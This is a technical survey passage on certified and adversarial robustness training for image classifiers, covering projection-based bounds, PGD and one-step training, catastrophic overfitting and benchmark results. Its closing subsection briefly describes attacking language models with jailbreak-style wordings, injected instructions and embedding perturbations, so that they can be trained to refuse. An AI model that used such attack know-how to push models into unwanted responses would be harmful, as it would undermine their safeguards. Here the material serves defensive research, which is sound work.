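By 2025, methods seem to have stopped computing the certified loss on a random subset of examples. The leading methods now rely on interval bounds, and De Palma defines certified training by a worst-case loss for each example, with no sampling beyond the usual batches. The mix of ordinary and certified loss is still in use. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), which trains networks to stay certifiable after compression, weights the ordinary loss by λ and the certified loss by 1 − λ. It computes both losses for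 each data point and averages their weighted sum over compressed versions of the network. Some recent method may still bound only a few images per batch, but it would gain little from this with interval bounds.

The shortage of computing time has moved from training to the final check. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained with a descendant of interval training. A leading verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, including 14.33% of those on the worst network. Memory is also a constraint. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the verifier could process 1,024 subproblems at once for MNIST networks but only 16 for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, the 200-class photo dataset on which MixTrain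 had certified 19.4%.

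## Estimating a certified bound with random projections

The projection method that competed with MixTrain saves time by estimating the part of each bound that is slowest to compute. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) pass a small set of random vectors through the network instead of the thousands needed for an exact calculation. The resulting estimate is good enough for training, but it does not certify robustness by itself.

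### The dual bound and its quadratic cost

The method speeds up the bound of Wong and Kolter, who enclose each ReLU in a convex region. Finding the lowest possible score then becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Solving one for every image and every rival class would take far too long. But every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a choice. They fix one adjustable number per ReLU instead of optimising it, which makes the bound a little looser than it could be.

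The backward pass needs limits ℓ and u on the input of every ReLU. It multiplies by 1 at a unit that is always active and by 0 at one that is always inactive. At an ambiguous unit, where ℓ is negative and u is positive, it multiplies by the slope u/(u − ℓ). The outcome is a linear function of the input, with coefficients a and constant b, and a bound on the score:

$$\text{score}\;\ge\;a\cdot x+b\;-\;\epsilon\sum_i|a_i|\;-\sum_{j\ \text{ambiguous}}|\ell_j|\max(0,-g_j)$$

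Here g_j is the coefficient of unit j's input in the linear function. The term with ε is the margin that a linear classifier loses. The last sum accounts for the gap between the ambiguous ReLUs and the straight lines that replace them.

In the two-unit network from the previous section, a is (1.5, 0), and the ambiguous second unit has limits of ±0.6 and g = −0.5. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as CROWN-IBP.

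The bound takes a lot of computation because of its sums of absolute values. Computing a·x alone only requires passing the vector x through the layers, because every step is linear. But to compute the ℓ1 norm ‖a‖₁, the sum of the |a_i|, we have to know each a_i separately before dropping its sign, which takes one vector per input coordinate. The last term likewise takes one vector per ambiguous unit. Because every hidden unit needs its own limits, the table of coefficients is large, and doubling both the width of the network and the size of the image quadruples it.

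Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one Titan X graphics card, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, its robust error, the share of test images without a certificate (100% minus certified accuracy), was 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried produced an error of 4.11%, so the bound was fairly tight. They suggested random projections as one way to scale the method to larger networks.

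### Cauchy projections

The standard Cauchy distribution has density 1/(π(1 + z²)). It looks like a bell curve with very heavy tails, so heavy that it has no mean. Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*, explain why it suits this problem. The characteristic function of a random variable z is the average of e^(itz), and it determines the distribution. For a standard Cauchy variable it equals e^(−|t|). If z₁, …, z_n are independent standard Cauchy variables and v₁, …, v_n are fixed weights, the characteristic function of the weighted sum is the product

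$$\prod_i e^{-|v_i t|}=e^{-\|v\|_1|t|}$$

This is the characteristic function of a standard Cauchy variable multiplied by ‖v‖₁, so the weighted sum has a Cauchy distribution with scale ‖v‖₁, the norm we want.

The median absolute value of the sampled weighted sums estimates their scale, ‖v‖₁. A standard Cauchy variable has absolute value at most t with probability (2/π) arctan t, which is 1/2 at t = 1, so its median absolute value is 1. The weighted sums follow the same distribution scaled by ‖v‖₁, so their median absolute value is ‖v‖₁.

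Take v = (3, −1, 2), with norm 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and five invented draws:

| Random numbers | Weighted sum | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −1.2, 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| −2.1, 0.3, −0.5 | −7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.1, 0.8, −0.6 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.3, −0.7, 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6, −31.0, −0.2 | 32.4 | 32.4 |

The median is 5.6, close to 6. The last draw raises the mean to 10.3. More draws would not help, because the absolute value of a Cauchy variable has an infinite mean. Li and colleagues credit the computer scientist Piotr Indyk with the idea of using the median instead.

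Normally distributed random numbers would avoid the outliers, but they would estimate the Euclidean length of v, √(9 + 1 + 4) = 3.7, which is the wrong quantity. Random signs have the same problem, which is why random corners of the box made poor attacks. Wong and colleagues use normal projections when the adversary's limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, because the bound then contains a Euclidean length.

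With r projections, the median has a standard deviation of roughly (π/2)/√r times the norm, which is 22% of the norm for 50 projections and 11% for 200. The formula gives 50% for ten, but it is unreliable for so few. The median is also biased upwards when r is small. According to Li and colleagues' formula, it is on average 12% too high with 11 projections and 2.5% too high with 51. They show that a maximum-likelihood estimate would have about a fifth less variance, but it requires solving an equation numerically for each norm.

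### The training algorithm

For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw r random vectors of Cauchy numbers, each with one entry per input coordinate, and push them through the first layer together with x. Every first-layer unit now has r random sums and one exact centre. Its limits are the centre plus or minus ε times the median absolute sum.
2. Use the limits to sort the ReLUs into active, inactive and ambiguous, and multiply everything that passes through them by 1, 0 or the slope.
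3. For the ambiguous units of this layer, draw r new Cauchy vectors. Scale each unit's entries by its slope and by |ℓ_j|.
4. Push all the vectors through the next layer, compute limits from the medians, and repeat up to the output.
5. Compute the loss at the worst outputs the estimated bound allows, and take a gradient step on the weights.

Step 3 works because max(0, −g) equals (|g| − g)/2. The last term of the bound thus splits into half an ℓ1 norm, which the projections estimate, and half an ordinary sum, which takes a single extra vector. (The theorem in the paper sets the scaling factors to zero for precisely the ambiguous units. This seems to be a misprint, because the proof in the appendix scales those units and drops the others.)

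The number of vectors no longer depends on the size of the network. The small MNIST network has 784 inputs and 4,804 units across three hidden layers, so the full bound needs up to 5,588 vectors. With 50 projections, the estimate needs 50 from the input and 50 from each hidden layer, for a total of 200, plus a few single vectors. Each vector still has to pass through the network, so the computation grows, but only in proportion to the network's size.

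The backward pass also saves memory, because a median depends only on the middle entry, so the gradient for each norm flows through only one of the r projections. In the example above, the gradient of the estimate with respect to v is the fourth draw, (1.3, −0.7, 0.5). This is a noisy version of the true norm's gradient, which is the pattern of signs (1, −1, 1). Over many draws, the gradients average to this pattern times a constant slightly above 1, because the average estimate is the same multiple of the norm for every v.

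### How errors in early layers spread

That reasoning applies to a single norm with everything else held fixed. In a deep network, the estimated bounds of one layer determine the slopes and offsets used in the next, so an early error changes the quantities that later projections estimate.

Overestimating the norm only loosens the bound, but underestimating it can make the bound invalid. In the two-unit network, the input of the second unit has coefficients (1, −2), so its norm is 3 and its limits are ±0.6. If the median is 2, the limits become ±0.4, and even if every later calculation is exact, the bound is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. This is not a lower bound, because the true minimum is 0.9. If the median is 4, the limits are ±0.8 and the bound is 0.8, which is loose but valid.

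An underestimate can remove a unit from the calculation. With the input at (1, 0.75), the second unit's input has centre −0.5 and true limits −1.1 and 0.1, so the unit is ambiguous. If the median is 20% too low, the estimated upper limit is −0.02, and the algorithm classes the unit as always inactive and omits it from the calculations for later layers.

MixTrain's average over a random subset of images is an unbiased estimate of the certified loss on the batch. The projected loss is biased, because noisy limits feed into slopes, sorting decisions and a curved loss function. With few projections the bias is probably upward, as it is for the median. Wong and colleagues plotted the relative error of the median for a single convolutional layer, before and after robust training. The errors were roughly normal and shrank with more projections, and they found no degenerate cases. They did not report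 the error of the whole-network bound that training minimises.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST is the only dataset on which Wong and colleagues also trained with the full bound. They call this exact training, although the bound is still only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the small network at ε = 0.1, robust error was 4.48% with exact training and 4.99% with 50 projections, and ordinary error was 1.26% and 1.37%, respectively.

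The abstract of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports only the improvement on earlier work, and the introduction claims "no degradation" from that work. The claim is true, since 4.99% is better than the previous year's 5.82%, but the better comparison is with the 4.48% from exact training. The difference is 51 test images out of 10,000, and with one figure for each method it is hard to tell how much is due to chance. For changes limited in Euclidean length, the order was reversed, with 56.48% for exact training and 56.32% for projections. Sampling therefore seems to raise the error bound only slightly on this network, perhaps by half a percentage point.

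Wong and colleagues also plotted robust error during training with 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 projections. Ten projections were enough to reach a test error comparable to that of exact training. With ten, an epoch took less than a minute on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti and used under 700 megabytes of memory, while the earlier method took about three minutes per epoch on a Titan X and used gigabytes.

Ten projections suffice even though each norm may be off by half, because training takes 1,200 steps per epoch with fresh random numbers and much of the error averages out over those steps. Wong and colleagues add that the noise acts as a regulariser, since the gap between training and test error was smaller with fewer projections. Part of this effect may be an artefact. If they measured training error with the projected bound, its upward bias at ten projections would raise the training error and narrow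 the gap without any real improvement.

On CIFAR-10, where exact training was not practical, they used 50 projections and 60 epochs:

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 61.1% | 47.3% | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 68.7% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 16.6% |
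| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

The large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and takes 9.7 times as long, about what linear scaling predicts. The previous best certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 20%, so this was a big advance. After all 60 epochs of training, the residual network also beats MixTrain's 50.4%.

At ε = 8/255 the large network does worse than the small one, probably because of the bound rather than the sampling. The bound's norm term penalises large coefficients, and Wong and colleagues found that it often drives many weights to exactly zero, leaving much of a large network unused.

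Their response was a cascade, in which each new network trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The robust errors in the abstract, 3.1% on MNIST and 36.4% on CIFAR-10, come from cascades. These are not guarantees of the same strength.

A cascade uses the label from the first network that certifies the input. The first network may certify the clean image but not a changed version of it, even though it gives both images the same label. The changed image then passes to the second network, which may certify a different label. The single-network figures do not have this problem.

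The clearest evidence of how the methods scale is a benchmark of one convolutional layer on MNIST-sized images. The exact method ran out of memory on a Titan X GPU at about 50,000 hidden units (the paper gives both 52,800 and 50,280), while random projections handled 4.2 million units in 0.96 seconds.

### Certifying the finished network

With an odd number of projections, the sample median falls below the true norm exactly half the time. A bound on the small MNIST network combines thousands of these medians, so some of them are almost certainly too low. Using more projections makes the underestimates smaller but not less frequent. A positive score from the projected bound therefore does not prove robustness.

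In the reviews NIPS published for *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), one referee objected that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound and proposed replacing "provable" in the title with "statistical guarantees". Wong and colleagues replied, as they also say in the paper, that one can compute the bound exactly at test time. The referee accepted that this was possible but still wanted the guarantee described as probabilistic.

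The referee is right about the bound used in training. But if the final check uses the full bound, each test image that passes has an exact certificate. The paper describes its test errors as upper bounds on the error under any allowed attack, which is correct only if they were computed with the full bound.

The full bound is more practical to compute at test time than during training. The computer doesn't have to store anything for gradients, so it can work through the table of coefficients in pieces. It also computes only 10,000 bounds for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with three million for sixty epochs of training. However, the time per image is still quadratic, and for a large enough network even one pass over the test set is too slow.

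### A high-probability certificate from the geometric mean

For such cases, Wong and colleagues replace the median with an estimate that rarely falls below the norm by more than a known factor. Let X₁, …, X_r be the random sums for one norm d, and let G be their geometric mean, the r-th root of the product of their absolute values. Li and colleagues show that for s between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X|^{-s}=\frac{d^{-s}}{\cos(\pi s/2)}$$

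G falls below (1 − τ)d exactly when G^(−sr) exceeds ((1 − τ)d)^(−sr). Markov's inequality says that a positive random variable exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Since the X's are independent, the average of G^(−sr) is the product of r copies of the formula above, and so

$$P\big(G\le(1-\tau)d\big)\;\le\;\left[\frac{(1-\tau)^{s}}{\cos(\pi s/2)}\right]^{r}$$

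The best choice of s is (2/π) arctan((2/π) ln(1/(1 − τ))). For a tolerance τ of 0.22, s is about 0.10 and the bracketed term is about 0.9876, which raised to the 200th power is 0.083. With 200 projections, G/(1 − 0.22) is therefore an upper bound on the norm with probability at least 91.7%.

This is not enough, because a certificate needs all its norms to be right at once. Wong and colleagues count them for the small MNIST network. Each of the 3,136 units in the first hidden layer needs one norm, for the input. Each of the 1,568 units in the second layer needs two, for the input and for the ambiguous units of the first layer, and each of the 100 units in the third needs three:

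$$N=3136+2\times1568+3\times100=6572$$

The margins at the output would add four norms for each of nine rival classes, or 36 more, which hardly changes the calculation. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the whole certificate may fail with probability 0.01, each norm may fail with probability 0.01/6572, or about 1.5 in a million. A single geometric mean of 200 projections meets that target only with a tolerance of about 0.44, which inflates every norm by a factor of 1.8.

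To avoid this, Wong and colleagues compute ten independent geometric means and keep the largest. The largest is too low only if all ten are, so each may fail with probability

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{6572}\right)^{1/10}\approx0.26$$

They state that 200 projections and a tolerance of 0.22 achieve this. By the formula above, these settings give 0.083, well below the 0.26 required, and a tolerance of 0.17 would be enough. At 0.22, the chance that any norm is too low is about one in ten million for a single image and about one in a thousand across all 10,000 MNIST test images.

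Taking the maximum is also unnecessary. A single geometric mean of all 2,000 projections has the same failure probability at the same tolerance, because the exponents add. This mean equals the geometric mean of the ten separate estimates, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the resulting bound is at least as tight.

The proof has a gap when applied to the training algorithm as written. The tail bound holds for a vector that is fixed before the random numbers are drawn, but the algorithm carries the same Cauchy numbers from the input through all the layers, so the slopes in later layers depend on limits estimated with those numbers. The union bound allows for dependence between the estimates, but not for a vector that depends on the random numbers. Drawing fresh Cauchy vectors for each layer, after fixing the limits of the layers before it, would repair the proof but require more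 passes.

### What the inflation does to the certified set

Dividing by 1 − 0.22 multiplies each estimated norm by about 1.28. For a linear classifier, this is equivalent to requiring a certificate at 1.28 times the actual ε. An image whose margin exceeds the true worst-case change by 10% therefore loses its certificate, even though it is robust at ε.

The inflation compounds in deeper networks. Suppose that in the two-unit network, at input (1, 0.5), every estimate before correction equals the true norm. After correction, the second unit's limits widen from ±0.6 to ±0.77. The term for ambiguous units grows from 0.3 to 0.44, because it contains both the wider limits and another inflated norm, and the input term grows from 0.3 to 0.38. Even with only one hidden layer, the total deduction from the score of 1.5 grows by 37%, and the bound drops from 0.9 to 0.68.

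Keeping the largest of ten estimates increases the overestimate. With 200 projections each, the largest is typically about 19% above the true norm, so the final figure is around 1.5 times the norm instead of 1.28. Pooling the projections and using a tolerance of 0.17 would reduce it to about 1.2 times the norm.

Wong and colleagues report no certified accuracy for this certificate, so the number of images it would lose is unknown, but it could be large. Wong and Kolter computed the largest ε at which they could certify each MNIST test image, and found that robust training had raised this value to about 0.1, the ε used in training. Images that barely pass the exact test will fail an inflated one. Training at a larger ε would leave some margin but lower ordinary accuracy.

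Random projections have no advantage for the network in the example. Ten repeats of 200 projections, from the input and from each of three hidden layers, require 8,000 vectors per image, while the full bound needs at most 5,588 and gives an exact certificate. The high-probability version becomes useful for networks like the residual one for CIFAR-10, where the full bound may need up to 110,000 vectors. The number of projections required grows only with the logarithm of the number of norms.

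## Approximating the worst input with short random-start attacks

While the projected bound estimates the worst-case loss from above, adversarial training estimates it from below, by attacking each image and training on the worst input found. It repeats this search for every image in every epoch, so the search has to be short. The search usually starts at a random point.

### Projected gradient descent

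Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for training. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. For one batch, training with K attack steps works like this:

1. Random start. For each image x, draw a point at random from the box of allowed inputs.
2. Ascent. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
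3. Projection. If a pixel has left the box, move it back to the nearest edge.
4. Do the ascent and the projection K times in total.
5. Weight update. Compute the loss at the final points, and take one gradient step on the weights to reduce it.

One round of ascent and projection is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

where Π denotes the projection onto the box.

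In the linear classifier example from the first section, the weights are (2, −1), the input is (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2. If the random start is (1.1, 0.45), the margin there is 1.75. With α = 0.1, the first two steps lead to (1.0, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.65), with margins of 1.45 and 1.15. The third leads to (0.8, 0.75), which is outside the box, so the projection moves it to (0.8, 0.7). The margin there is 0.9, the true worst case.

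A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD reaches the worst corner if it takes enough steps. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, and PGD can end at a local maximum, an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the box.

### One-step and free training

Training with K-step PGD takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch, K for the attack and one for the weight update.

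The obvious way to reduce computation is to set K to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. Networks trained on FGSM were not robust to PGD, as You and Lee recount in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025). In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training can work if the attack starts at a random point in the box. Their method takes two passes per batch.

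Ali Shafahi and colleagues had found a different way to reduce computation in 2019, in *Adversarial training for free!* Their method uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so every pass improves the attack and updates the weights. It repeats each batch m times in a row so the perturbation can build up, and it cuts the number of epochs by a factor of m, so the total work is about the same as in ordinary training. However, the perturbation is always slightly out of date because the weights change after every pass.

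| Training method | Passes per batch | Weight updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 1 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41 | 1 |
| Free, m replays | m | m |

These counts predict real training times fairly well. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned an image classifier against one-step and seven-step attacks. One-step training was 4.1 times faster, close to the table's prediction of 4. Seven-step training took 6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning when they trained all the weights, and 17 times as long when they trained only the last layer. The second ratio is larger because attacking the pixels requires sending a gradient back through the whole network, which ordinary training of the last layer doesn't.

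A random start can make a single step weaker. Wong, Rice and Kolter used a step of 1.25ε, which is 0.25 in the linear example. Starting from (1.1, 0.45), this step ends at (0.85, 0.7), where the margin is 1.0 instead of 0.9. Averaged over all starting points, this attack achieves 86% of the worst-case shift on a linear model, whereas plain FGSM achieves all of it. The random start must therefore help training for some reason other than attack strength.

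### How much a short attack can miss

The attack loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, however many steps or starts the attack uses. Using more of them can shrink the error. Averaging over a large batch does not remove this bias, because the estimate is either too low or exact for every image.

Restarts reduce the bias slowly when few starting points lead to a misclassified input. If a fraction p of starting points do, r independent starts all miss with probability (1 − p)^r. For images with p = 0.001, a test with 100 restarts would pass about 90% as robust. With 1,000 restarts it would still pass 37%, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000.

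In practice p is unknown, but if 100 starts all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 3%. The image may still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one bad input and may have a better way of finding it than random starts.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that random starts were good enough. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points, found many distinct local maxima with very similar losses, and inferred that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Wang and colleagues disputed this in *MixTrain* with an interval attack, which uses interval gradients to choose a promising region and then runs PGD from there. Unlike an ordinary gradient, which describes the loss at a single point, an interval gradient is the slope of the linear functions that enclose the network's output over a whole region, so it can point past a local maximum.

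The experiment used 1,024 test images and two MNIST networks trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, and every attack had the same computing time. The Carlini-Wagner attack is another gradient-based search.

| Hidden units | Attack success: PGD | Attack success: Carlini-Wagner | Attack success: interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| 10,240 | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |

On the smaller network, PGD had a budget of about 7,200 iterations, enough for 180 starts of 40 steps each, as in training, though Wang and colleagues do not say how they divided it. PGD still missed at least 17 images in every 100 that a better-placed start could break. In a further test with 100,000 random starts, PGD again found small, concentrated losses, while the interval attack found many inputs with much larger losses. Similar results from many random starts therefore do not show that PGD has found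 the worst input.

A stronger attack doesn't necessarily improve training. On a small MNIST network, training against PGD quickly reached 89.3% empirical robust accuracy, while training against the interval attack had still not converged after 12 hours. The interval attack also loses most of its advantage on networks trained with MixTrain, where it beat PGD by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained networks have zero certified accuracy, up to 97 points below their empirical accuracy. Some of this gap may be real weakness that PGD misses. But the interval attack added at most 17 points, on other networks, so most of the gap probably comes from the loose verifier, since PGD training does nothing to keep its bounds tight, although only an exact verifier could confirm this.

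### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. Partway through a run, accuracy against PGD drops to almost nothing, often within one epoch, while the network continues to resist the one-step attack it trains on. This is catastrophic overfitting. A random start makes it less likely but does not rule it out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255, twice the usual value. They compared the best checkpoint with the final network. (AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of strong attacks.)

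| Accuracy | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| On unaltered images | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| Under one-step attack | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| Under 10-step PGD | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Under AutoAttack | 12.6% | 0.0% |

An invented example shows how both kinds of accuracy can hold at once. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the clean image, 3.0 halfway to the edge of the box and 0.1 at the edge. A single large step jumps over the peak and lands at the edge, where the loss is 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak.

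Training can therefore change the bias of a short attack. Gradient descent can lower the attack loss either by lowering the worst-case loss or by reshaping the loss surface so that the attack misses the maximum. Computing certified bounds for a random subset of images avoids this problem, because each certified loss is a valid upper bound on that image's worst-case loss, regardless of which images are sampled.

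### Explanations and remedies

Recent papers mostly agree on the symptoms but disagree about the cause. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame the fixed size of the attack step. They took a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, much like the peak in the invented example. Their remedy uses gradients that training already computes to estimate how strongly the loss surface bends. It sets a large maximum step where the surface is nearly straight and a smaller one where it bends, then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum.

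On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier one-step methods each reached 1.9%. The ablation only partly fits the explanation. Removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, but removing the random draw lowered it by only 0.2 points, so the variety that Teymourian and colleagues emphasise seems to matter less than the size of the step. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, so the adaptive rule made almost no adjustments.

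SORA also changes the direction of the error. Its largest step is 2ε, and it keeps pixels within their valid range but does not project the input back into the perturbation set. N-FGSM, a popular one-step method from 2022, also omits this projection. Both can train on inputs outside the set, so the loss they minimise may be higher or lower than the worst-case loss inside it.

A second account attributes catastrophic overfitting to drift in the weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved it every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this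 line, but the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. On this view, the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so minimizing that loss does not bring them back.

Pan's measurements also show how easily a weak test can mislead. After the collapse, a three-step attack reported robust accuracy rising to 86%.

The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than 8 points. The average stayed robust through the collapse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because with Pan's settings the latest 100 batches contribute only 5% of the average. Better evidence comes from 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in an earlier benchmark. The average never collapsed in seven of them, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the unaveraged weights did.

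Pan added the reset to a new one-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed. But three of the four never triggered it, so the evidence that it works comes from only one run, which finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset triggered one epoch later in that run, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

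Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in training data that a network learns to associate with a class. They propose that one-step perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network classifies by this pattern instead of the image. To test this, they added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, the run in the table above did not collapse, and the final network had 34.0% accuracy under 10-step PGD instead of zero. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but only briefly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives another description, in which the network loses features that several classes share.

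These explanations may all be partly right. A drift in the weights could produce the peak that a fixed step jumps over, and the network could use a class-specific pattern to create that peak. Stopping the collapse by addressing one explanation doesn't show that the others are wrong. Both Pan and Teymourian and colleagues found that gradients within the box stop pointing in similar directions shortly before robustness falls. This warning came about 50 batches ahead in Teymourian and colleagues' run and 200 to 300 batches ahead in Pan's, which is less than one epoch.

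Other remedies leave the attack alone. You and Lee replace the loss at the attacked input x + δ with an upper bound on it:

$$L(f(x))+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_f L(f(x))+\tfrac14\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2$$

Here f(x) is the network's vector of outputs. If an attack changes the outputs for two classes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the first class is correct, the loss at the attacked input is 1.31 and the bound is 1.73. The last term penalises any large change in the outputs, which smooths the loss surface. However, the bound holds only for the input change δ that the attack found. The loss at that input is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an upper bound on it could be above or below the worst-case loss and does not certify robustness.

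Starting from robust weights may avoid the problem, though the robust pre-training itself takes compute. When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned robustly pre-trained networks, plain FGSM did not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. It took a quarter of the time of seven-step PGD and lost 0.39 and 1.39 points of robustness, respectively. Adding a random start did not help; average robust accuracy was 53.3% with it and 53.7% without it. Fine-tuning all the weights became unstable from 12/255, but training only the last layer remained stable even at 32/255.

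### The FastAT benchmark

Most of these papers use their own networks and training schedules, so their figures are hard to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with time and memory for CIFAR-10. LIET and NuAT are one-step methods with extra safeguards against collapse.

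| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 | 1.4 |
| PGD | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 | 1.3 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 | 1.9 |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 | 1.4 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 | 1.4 |
| Free training | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 | 1.4 |
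| FGSM, random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 | 1.4 |
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 | 1.4 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. These methods clearly surpass plain PGD, but the fast methods all use averaged weights, so PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison. LIET comes within half a point of it on both CIFAR datasets and matches it on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 37% of the time. Pan's later method with the reset does slightly better still, scoring 50.45%, 27.15% and 20.47% on the three datasets, and takes about an hour on CIFAR-10. Pan also helped develop the benchmark and LIET, and tuned the new method separately for each dataset, so an independent replication would be useful.

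The two original shortcuts, free training and random-start FGSM, are both six or seven points behind averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. The spread of 5.3 points for random-start FGSM suggests that some of its runs collapsed. The benchmark understates the effect of collapse because it keeps whichever checkpoint did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, so a collapsed run contributes its weights from before the collapse. The 37.3% for plain FGSM is probably the score of a network that stopped learning early.

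Short attacks save time but hardly any memory. PGD runs its passes one after another and can reuse the same memory for each, so it needs no more than FGSM. Some fast methods need much more because they store a perturbation for every training image, to use as the starting point for the next attack on that image. One of them, FGSM-PGI, used 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny ImageNet, while PGD used 4.5.

The choice of attack also affects how methods rank. Under 50-step PGD, LIET beats averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 by 56.0% to 54.2%, but under AutoAttack it is half a point behind. SSAT, another one-step method, drops from 51.5% under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack, so even a 50-step attack can overstate robustness by 13 points.

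### Adversarial training of language models

For a language model, the outer problem is to train it to refuse harmful requests, or to ignore instructions that an outsider planted in a document. The inner problem is to find the wording that most raises the probability of the unwanted response. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attack cannot take small steps along a gradient. It has to try candidate wordings, which is slow.

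A cheaper inner problem perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write it as

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for a prompt x, y is the unwanted response, and each token's vector may move by at most ε. PGD works on this problem as it does on pixels, and ten steps take ten passes.

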